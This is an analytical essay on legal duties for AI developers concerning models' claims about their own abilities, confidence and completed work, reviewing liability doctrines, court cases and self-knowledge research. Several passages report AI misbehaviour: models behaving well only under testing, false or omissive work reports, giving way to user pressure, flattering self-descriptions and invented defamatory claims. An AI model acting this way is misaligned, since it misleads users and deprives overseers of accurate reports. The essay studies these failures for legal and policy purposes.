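Someone would still have to pay any damages or fines, and Hernandez Delgado finds examples in existing law of how this could work. In Spain, a community of flat owners or an investment fund is not a legal person, but people can sue it and authorities can fine it. An AI agent could similarly have a human representative and its own pool of money, perhaps a share of its revenue or a prepaid computing budget held in escrow. A regulator could also withdraw the agent's right to use computing power or put it under outside management.

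The money in the pool would come from the company anyway. Hernandez Delgado's criteria also include protecting the people behind the entity from automatic liability, which could leave victims worse off. If the pool held $1 million and a patient won $5 million, she would recover a fifth of her damages unless she could also sue the developer. A fine would not itself change the model, since only the developer can retrain it. Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens.

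A direct duty would therefore add little for statements about capability limits if the company is liable for what its model says, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's statements. The duty might matter more for an agent that no identifiable company controls.

### A duty of calibration

A law could cover only a model's statements about itself. The company would have to ensure that the model's claims about its abilities, confidence and completed work match its record. Both earlier proposals contain part of this idea. Wachter and colleagues list missing signs of uncertainty as a defect, and Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators test calibration.

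Claims about completed work are the easiest to check. If a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests, and its log shows that it ran none, the report was false. Some claims about abilities can also be checked without statistics. If ChatGPT could not hand users over to a human, as Zane Shamblin's parents allege, its message about doing so was false every time it appeared.

Stated confidence is different, because a model that is 90 per cent sure ought to be wrong one time in ten. Imagine that one medical chatbot in ten is badly overconfident, so that its answers are right only 70 per cent of the time when it claims 90 per cent, and that the others are well calibrated. A patient gets a wrong answer from a chatbot that claimed 90 per cent. The chance that she was using an overconfident one is

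(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.25.

Her wrong answer has raised the probability from 10 to 25 per cent, which is far from proof.

A court would need a large sample of answers to judge whether a model's stated confidence was accurate. Experts could mark 1,000 answers that the model gave with 90 per cent confidence. A calibrated model would get about 900 right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. In roughly 95 samples out of 100, the number right would fall between 881 and 919. If the experts found only 820 right, more than eight standard deviations too few, the company could not attribute the shortfall to chance. A sample of 20 would be much less conclusive, since a calibrated model would get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time.

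The answers should come from real conversations, because a developer's own test questions may be easier than the ones users ask. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release, if the users consent. The questions must also be reasonably varied, because a thousand versions of one question about lamotrigine are closer to a single test than to a thousand.

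An average can hide the weakness that matters most. In the invented figures below, every answer has a stated confidence of 90 per cent.

| Type of question | Answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Medication | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

This model is perfectly calibrated overall, yet a patient who relied on its 90 per cent confidence would be wrong almost half the time. Evans and colleagues make the same point with ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false, all given with 90 per cent confidence. They would therefore keep the rule against negligent falsehoods even for a calibrated system. A court should also test a model on each important subject separately. It would then need a stricter threshold or a second sample, because a model tested on 20 subjects at the usual 5 per cent significance level would fail about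 one of them by chance.

The law would also have to translate words into numbers, since chatbots more often write "definitely" than "95 per cent". A regulator could ask ordinary users what probability of being right they think such words convey, and what probability a statement with no qualifier conveys. This fits the approach of Evans and colleagues, who would weigh each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely listeners are to adopt it.

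Like the ban on deception, this duty would be more useful to regulators than to injured patients, who would still have to prove that they would have acted differently if the answer had included the 54 per cent figure.

### Contested truths, refusals and free speech

Evans and colleagues take seriously the danger that a government or political party might capture the body that judges whether models' statements are true and use it for censorship. Their main safeguard is to penalise overconfidence but not opinions. A model could take either side on whether minimum wages cost jobs, provided it made clear that the evidence is disputed. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Many rulings would be provisional, so that an early mistake did not bind later evaluators. Wachter and colleagues likewise insist that no single body, public or private,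 should be the sole arbiter of truth.

A calibration duty reduces this problem, because evaluators can draw their sample from questions with settled answers, such as what a drug's official label states. They would still have to decide which questions are settled, and if they left out the contested ones, nobody would check how confident the model sounds about economics or history.

A second objection is that companies would protect themselves by making their models refuse or hedge. Evans and colleagues reply that people dislike constant caveats, so developers would compete to avoid them. This reply relies heavily on competition, and a company that fears lawsuits may accept annoying some users. Requiring calibration is a better answer to hedging, because a model that claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time is also miscalibrated. But the law would have to treat underconfidence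 as a breach, as well as overconfidence.

Calibration tests don't penalise refusals, so a model that answered only easy questions could pass every test. A patient who can't reach a doctor might then lose a useful source of help. Evans and colleagues recognise that a system that says nothing is trivially truthful, and they want developers to aim for usefulness as well. A regulator could publish each model's refusal rate beside its calibration results. It could also keep penalties for small deviations low, as Evans and colleagues suggest, so that a company would have less reason to make its model refuse a whole subject.

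On free speech, they reply that the rules would restrict AI systems and leave people free to say what they like. That answer is incomplete in the United States, where courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and users may have a right to receive it. A general duty of truth would also be open to challenge under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

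The narrower duty is easier to defend. When a coding agent reports that it has finished a job, it is describing a company's product to a customer, so a state could treat a false report much like a deceptive advertisement. A company could reply that a conversation is not an advertisement, especially when the user pays nothing. Limiting the duty to paid products would strengthen the comparison to advertising, but it would leave out everyone who asks a free chatbot medical questions.

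## The case against relying on disclosure

Every duty considered so far is based on the assumption that people with better information about an AI system will make better decisions. Sceptics doubt this and would rather have developers build safer systems, or pay for the harm their systems cause regardless of any warnings they gave.

### Fixing the danger before warning about it

American product law already limits how far makers can rely on disclosure. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a maker that could remove a danger at reasonable cost must adopt the safer design and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach every user, and that users may be inattentive or have little motive to comply. In its example, a worker loses his balance as he jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, and the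 machinery severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still sue over the design, because the warning couldn't have kept him from slipping and a guard might have prevented the injury.

A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, adds that redesign relies only on the manufacturer, who understands the product far better than its users do. A warning works only if users respond to it, and their responses are hard to predict.

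The developer whose chatbot misses one in five dangerous drug combinations could have the chatbot look up every pair of drugs in a database like those pharmacists use. If 1,000 people a month would otherwise get a dangerously wrong answer, a lookup that caught 90 per cent of the errors would leave 100 people exposed, while a notice that 30 per cent of users obeyed would leave 700. The availability of the lookup would also give an injured user a strong case, because she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it.

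Bowen Wan's parents would find this harder, since no database lists the plans a chatbot should not approve. OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse every question about reducing epilepsy drugs, but that would also turn away patients who want to understand a schedule their doctor gave them.

### Always one more warning

Henderson and Twerski, the Restatement's lead drafters, made the best-known case against warning claims in a 1990 article. As Geistfeld summarises it, juries tend to find a warning inadequate because it did not include more about the risk that injured the plaintiff, or did not stress that risk enough. This mistake is easy to make because everyone knows after an accident which risk mattered, and adding a line to a label seems to do no harm. Makers respond by warning about everything, and users stop reading. This harms future users, who are not in court, when they miss an important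 warning among the trivial ones.

The same thing could happen with chatbots. If 20 in every 1,000 answers contain a serious error and every answer carries a warning, a user sees the warning under 49 sound answers for each bad one and soon learns to ignore it. If 50 of those answers were about medicines and 15 of the 50 were wrong, a warning shown only under those 50 would appear with about two sound answers for each bad one. But if every verdict led the developer to add warnings on another subject, every answer would eventually carry one again.

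Geistfeld thinks Henderson and Twerski underestimate juries. He works out what an adequate warning must do, turns this into jury instructions, and concludes that they raise no especially difficult questions. He also explains why warnings matter even when the law on product design works well. That law gives makers a reason to add safety features that are worth their cost, but it usually leaves customers to decide whether the product is worth its remaining risks, and they can't decide sensibly unless someone tells them what those risks are.

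In a later article, Henderson and Twerski proposed requiring plaintiffs to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", specifying what the maker should have told people, how, and to whom. The Jotwell reviewer supports the idea and cites studies in which consumers made worse choices as they received more information. A critic who replied to the review objected that Henderson had no evidence for assuming that workers would ignore a clear warning about cancer.

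The proposal would suit chatbots. The plaintiff's lawyers would have to write the missing notice, and the developer could use its records to show how often that notice would have appeared and how often the answer above it was right. This would give the jury some idea of the drawbacks of adding another warning.

### Disclosure in other fields

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, conclude that mandatory disclosures rarely achieve their purpose. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), cover loan documents, medical consent forms, privacy notices, the warnings that American police read to suspects, and many other examples.

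Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that it depends on too many people doing their part well. Legislators must pick the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and the public must read, understand and use them. If half of users noticed a warning, half of those understood it and half of those acted on it, it would change the behaviour of one user in eight. Shortening the text doesn't solve the problem, because the subjects are complicated and each disclosure competes with all the others for attention. Legislators still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and they tend to require more of it when it fails.

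This argument is very strong against using system cards to inform ordinary users. Someone with a question about her tablets won't read a long technical document first. The argument is weaker against a one-sentence notice beside the answer, which she could use at once, though only experiments can show whether people do use such notices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also observe that people usually want advice, not data. A hospital pharmacist or a journalist could turn a developer's table of errors into advice, so publishing the table might help patients who never see it.

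### Paying for the harm

If people ignore most of what companies tell them, the law could adopt a broad rule of strict liability, under which a developer would pay whenever its chatbot's errors injured someone, regardless of what it had disclosed. The developer would have a reason to choose whichever precaution prevented the most harm for the money, whether that was a database, a refusal to answer or a notice. Courts would not have to guess what the victim would have done with a better label.

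Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, objects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers would bear the cost of their models' mistakes while other people enjoy much of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 medical answers are worth $50 each to the people who receive them but earn the developer only $1 each, and one wrong answer causes a $20,000 injury. The answers are worth $50,000 in total, so people are $30,000 better off even after the injury. But a developer that had to pay for the injury would lose $19,000 and would probably stop answering medical questions. A general subsidy for AI companies would not change this, because the developer would still save money by refusing those questions.

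A milder approach works through contracts. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticizes developers for making grand claims in their marketing and then disclaiming everything in their warranty terms. It proposes requiring warranties that cover accuracy, safety and reliability, among other things. That could help the small business whose coding agent skipped half of a job, because contract law compensates people for lost money. But someone would still have to decide how accurate a coding agent must be to satisfy its warranty, which would require much the same measurements as a disclosure rule.

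### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but would make carelessness easier to prove. At present, a plaintiff probably needs an expert witness who understands how developers train and test models. Ramakrishnan expects such witnesses to be scarce because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

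Courts already have a way around this problem for ordinary products. If a new kettle explodes, many states let the jury infer from the explosion that the kettle was defective. Negligence law has a similar rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). An older version requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever injured her, while a newer one requires her to show that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan builds on the newer version because asking who controlled a model does little to separate careless developers from careful ones.

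Under his malfunction doctrine, the plaintiff would first have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way and that this caused her injury. He suggests two tests for identifying such a flaw, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model would malfunction if it did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it. Under the second, it would malfunction if it violated a clear safety expectation of its users or of other people. A chatbot that encouraged a user to kill himself would meet both tests.

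The case would then go to the jury, which could find the developer negligent without hearing from an expert. Ramakrishnan thinks this inference is fair because a flaw so serious suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed it, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The jury would not have to draw the inference, and the developer could present evidence of its care. He also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had not been negligent.

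The doctrine would help with some of the failures that disclosure is meant to address. Wan's parents could plausibly argue that everyone expects a chatbot not to help a patient with epilepsy come off her medication in secret. A missed drug interaction is a harder case. OpenAI could point to its footer and argue that nobody clearly expected every answer to be right, so a company's disclosures would still affect the outcome.

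Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the harm their systems cause, or to keep quiet about what they find. He suggests extra damages for developers that do not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harmful incidents. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. A serious objection to replacing disclosure rules with liability is therefore that the public might end up knowing less about what AI systems get wrong.

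### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, comes closer to making companies pay for harm regardless of what they disclosed. According to EU Monitor, member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Products that reached the market before it applies stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including through a software update, can bring an older product under the new rules.

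The directive imposes strict liability for defective products. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. This settles the matter in Europe, but American courts are still divided over whether software is a product.

The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's bad advice makes the software defective, because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader was hurt by following advice in one of its columns. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A chatbot maker could rely on this decision, but the patient could reply that a newspaper only carries a columnist's words, while the maker's software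 generates a chatbot's advice. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading it, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The patient seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its labelling, instructions and reasonably foreseeable uses, so a company can influence what people may expect by explaining what its product is for. But under recital 31, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A company would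 therefore struggle to argue that a user should have noticed the disclaimer under the chat box, although a court may reduce her damages if her fault contributed to the injury.

The directive also contains something like Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Courts must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. It also has a defence if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

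Companies can't contract out of these rules, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, property used only for work, or data used for professional purposes, so the small business whose coding agent skipped work would get no compensation.

### Disclaimers in court

Two rulings on chatbots' false statements show how much a disclaimer can matter when a plaintiff has to rely on other law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, no disclaimer about the chatbot was in evidence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

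In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) held for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot's wrong answer was negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Another company could still argue that a clear warning made it unreasonable to rely on its chatbot.

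OpenAI used a similar argument successfully in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, according to the ABA Journal. After further questions, it invented an accusation that a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl discovered within about 90 minutes that this was false and never published it. Walters sued for defamation, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who repeats a story while admitting it may not be true. He argued in a brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability.

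In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge refused to treat a company as negligent merely because it knows its model makes mistakes, since that would make any chatbot developer liable for every error. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

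An analysis from the think tank AEI welcomes the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* as a reason for AI companies to be open about their products' problems. But OpenAI's disclaimers were mostly generic, so the ruling gives companies little reason to write targeted ones. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, writes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, these lawsuits have no future. He also thinks Walters's case was too weak to draw many lessons from. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, questions whether disclaimers will be as effective a defense as people come to trust AI more.

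Defamation suits over AI have continued. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to escape a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results because it considered them Google's own words. Google is challenging that ruling.

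*Moffatt* and *Walters* come from different countries and areas of law, but they are compatible because Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money, while Riehl suspected an error and checked. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are probably more like Moffatt, but they see a disclaimer like the ones Riehl saw. If courts hold that this disclaimer makes it unreasonable to rely on the answer, a generic warning will protect the company even when it doesn't help the user. The EU's approach is better for physical injuries, because a court there asks what safety the public at large may expect, not what a particular user knew.

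### Limits that developers can't remove

People who favour disclosure can agree that developers should fix what they can, and still want users to know about the rest. Italy's competition authority accepted that current technology can't prevent hallucinations altogether. Under Comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough if no safer design is reasonably available. Compensation is a poor substitute for avoiding an injury, and Scott Winters would presumably rather have seen a doctor in time than win damages for an embolism.

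A developer could describe a weakness as unavoidable when it is only expensive to fix. A weakness that nobody could fix when a model was released may also have a cheap remedy six months later. Under the EU directive, a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. That rule is fair to a company that sells a finished product, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers and can change overnight. If such a developer discloses a serious weakness and someone is later injured by it, a court could reasonably require the developer to explain why it had not fixed the problem by then.

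## Whether models can report their own limits

Scott Winters's lawyers allege that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain. A duty of truth or calibration would require a good answer to that question, so it matters whether models can give one. Researchers have tested models' statements about themselves before, during and after a task, and have counted the disclaimers in their medical answers. They mostly tested models that companies have since replaced, so their results are better evidence of how self-reports fail than of how often today's models get them wrong.

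### Forecasts before the work starts

A model's forecast of its own success is most useful before the work starts, when the user can still take the job elsewhere. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such forecasts on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models. Their first experiment used 1,140 short programming tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. In a separate run, each model attempted every task.

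Every model was overconfident, forecasting a higher success rate on average than it achieved. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, giving those tasks somewhat higher forecasts. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed better at predicting which tasks they would solve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so a customer who pays for a stronger model doesn't necessarily get a better forecast.

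Overconfidence is easier to correct than weak discrimination, which is a poor ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. If a model's stated confidence averages 85 per cent but it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its developer can measure the gap and lower the figures before users see them. But lowering every figure by 25 points leaves the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination. A calibration duty could therefore give users accurate averages fairly soon, while leaving them unsure which tasks not to give the model.

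Small changes in a task can also change a model's forecast of whether it can do the task. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models rated as feasible. The researchers then swapped technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 46 per cent of the altered problems as infeasible, and GPT-4o, the model Winters used, rated 79 per cent as infeasible. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had mistaken their memory of familiar problems for ability. Some of the reversals may have been correct, though, because some altered problems may no longer have made sense, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. Even if only half of the reversals were mistakes, a patient could easily get a different self-report by rephrasing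 her question. Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages may no longer hold.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment shows how an overconfident forecast leads to a bad decision. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and declining it cost nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

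*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1),

so a contract is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent.

The researchers chose the contracts so that, on average, a model could do half of them. Accepting all nine or declining all nine would therefore earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the contracts it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 over nine. If a model instead estimates an 80 per cent chance of success on every contract, its expected earnings by that estimate are 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 in all. It would therefore accept all nine and earn nothing on average.

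After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether its code had worked and how much it had earned so far, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, with average forecasts above 50 per cent even though half of the contracts were too hard for them.

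The models that improved did so mainly by declining more contracts, and only slightly by getting better at telling which were feasible. A hypothetical example with ten contracts shows how this can happen.

| Contracts | Model can do | Model can't do | Confidence at first | Confidence after some failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 4 | 2 | 90% | 65% |
| Four | 1 | 3 | 70% | 45% |

At first the model accepts all ten contracts, succeeds at five and breaks even. After lowering every forecast by 25 points, it accepts only the first six, succeeds at four and makes $2. Its average confidence is now 57 per cent, which is still too high, and its discrimination hasn't changed. The real models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led them to turn down many more contracts.

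Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts. The losses came from errors in those forecasts. When the stakes are higher, a modest error can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a coding job earns a small business $1,000 if the agent succeeds and costs it $4,000 if the agent fails. The job is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. If the agent claims a 90 per cent chance, the job appears to be worth $500 on average. If the true chance is 70 per cent, the business loses $500 on average. A regulator could use this kind of calculation to estimate the financial cost of miscalibration without waiting for a customer to prove an injury.

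There are two reasons not to expect the same improvement in ordinary use. The contracts came from tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, which are probably easier to tell apart than borderline ones. The models also learned the result of every attempt immediately. A coding agent can often get such feedback by running tests, but a patient who has followed bad advice about a drug may not find out for weeks, and by then she may have no reason to tell the chatbot.

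### Forecasts during a long job

In the third experiment, models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects. A model could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command, and after each step it had to forecast its chance of completing the task. The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task.

Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their later forecasts were worse at telling the two apart. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling them apart as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others, and some did worse.

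If a law had required coding agents to warn a client when a job was going badly, the Sonnet models would have done this poorly, because their confidence tended to rise even when they were failing. Several of them were better at telling success from failure after they had submitted their work and the researchers asked them to reflect on it. A required review at the end of a job might therefore be more useful than updates during it, although the client would already have paid for the work.

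Human contractors are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues did not compare models with people on these tasks, but they cite earlier research in which models predicted their own success on trivia questions about as well as people did, or better. Customers who have hired people before know to discount a builder's estimate, but few people have much experience doing this with chatbots.

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in these experiments. Forecasts improved across the Claude models in the first experiment, which is a reason to expect better forecasts from their successors. The third experiment is a reason to test that on long jobs before relying on it.

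### Predictions about conduct

Some capability limits are patterns of behaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Winters's repeated questions help him only if ChatGPT's replies depend on the evidence rather than his persistence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such patterns in themselves.

In one of nine evaluations, the researchers measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates. Other evaluations covered bias between demographic groups, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 when predicted and measured rates rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. They tested nine models from six companies, running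 three of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with a question about the model itself | +0.04 |
| The model's own measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about the model itself | +0.24 |
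| The exact test questions, with a question about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave. A model that sees the exact questions predicts its own behaviour at +0.24. If that reflected self-knowledge, the predictions should get worse when the question is about AI agents in general instead of the model itself. They got slightly better, by an amount small enough to be chance. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own.

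One evaluation measured how well a model did in different subjects and compared the results with the model's own predictions. The correlation was +0.06 when the researchers described the situation and asked the model where it would do well, and +0.43 when they gave it the exact questions. Other models' test results predicted its strong and weak subjects at +0.83, because models tend to do badly in the same subjects. A company that wants to know where its new model is weak would therefore learn much more from a competitor's test results than from asking the model. This supports the suggestion, from the case about farm cultivators, that a weakness published by one developer should put its rivals on notice.

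Models also described themselves favourably. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, a model's predictions about itself were on average 15 percentage points lower than its predictions about AI agents in general. If it predicted that AI agents would give way to pressure 40 per cent of the time, it might predict 25 per cent for itself. The gap fell to 9 points when models saw the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs a fresh test, but the direction matches what they had predicted beforehand.

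If a developer published its model's self-description as a statement of limits, the result would be rather like an advertisement. A customer who asks a chatbot whether it would ever mislead her should give little weight to a reassuring reply. Asking what AI systems in general tend to do would give her a forecast that is about as accurate and less flattering to the chatbot.

The largest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released successors to theirs. These three models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small advantage.

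### Accounts of finished work

Some current models sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports on completed work, even though these reports should be easier to get right because they describe something that has already happened. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reported that in two of its tests, its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

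A report can also mislead by omission. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add up her sales for the year. The file for March is missing, so the agent adds up the other eleven months and reports the total. Every figure in the report may be correct, but she will think she sold less than she did. The report might comply with a law that only required each statement to be accurate by itself, but it would violate a ban on misleading people.

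A legal duty would still be easier to enforce here than for forecasts, because the agent's log would show the failed attempt to open the March file. The deployer could have a separate program find such errors and add them to the report, so the customer would not have to rely on the agent to mention them. An agent's exaggerated praise for its own work would be harder to catch, because a log records what the agent did but not how good the result is.

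### Disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots often tell people who ask medical questions to see a doctor, or add that they can't give a diagnosis. These are the self-reports patients are most likely to see, and their frequency varies greatly between studies.

In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Reassuringly, all four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases.

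But a model isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong about a more dangerous illness. A chatbot may handle chest pain well by sending everyone to hospital, and still give poor advice about a rash that isn't urgent. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was accurate, so their results can't show whether the models were more cautious when they were more likely to be wrong. A disclosure of capability limits would have to indicate when a model is more likely to be wrong.

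A smaller study did compare disclaimers with harmful answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm, 2025) described ten eye problems as a patient might and put each to both chatbots five times. ChatGPT-4o included a disclaimer in 41 per cent of its answers, and 50 per cent of its answers were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1 the figures were 58 and 38 per cent.

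The chatbots' answers were no safer on the cases where they never included a disclaimer. For ChatGPT-4o, there were three such cases out of ten (a white pupil in a child, sudden double vision and a damaged cornea). Adding up the figures for each case shows that 11 of its 15 answers on those three were potentially harmful, compared with 14 of 35 on the other seven. DeepSeek R1 never included a disclaimer on four cases, and 8 of its 20 answers there were potentially harmful, compared with 11 of 30 on the rest. With so few cases, the difference for ChatGPT-4o could be partly luck. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of what was harmful, and both models are now out of date. Still, neither chatbot's results gave patients a reason to treat the absence of a disclaimer as a good sign.

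Images may make the problem worse. In November 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten models about lower back pain (*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 2026). On written questions, about 88 per cent of the models' recommendations were accurate, and 207 of the 250 answers carried a disclaimer. When the researchers gave the models five difficult cases that included medical scans, the models read the scans poorly, yet only 14 of the 50 answers carried a disclaimer.

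Five deliberately hard cases are too few to establish a general rule. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a study of hip X-rays, older models included disclaimers far more often, with rates ranging from 60 per cent of answers for Claude to 97 per cent for GPT-4o. The wording of the request may explain some of this variation. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* reports that, with one style of prompt, GPT-4o added a caution to 1.3 per cent of its answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. With another style, the figure was around 70 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will still give the cautions it gave in testing once a deployer adds its own instructions.

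A law could require a disclaimer in every medical answer. This would keep cautions from disappearing on the hardest questions, but it would have the same weakness as ChatGPT's footer. A developer that knew from testing that its model often mishandled questions about double vision could instead have the product display a specific warning whenever someone asked about it, without relying on the model to detect its own limits.

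### What training can add

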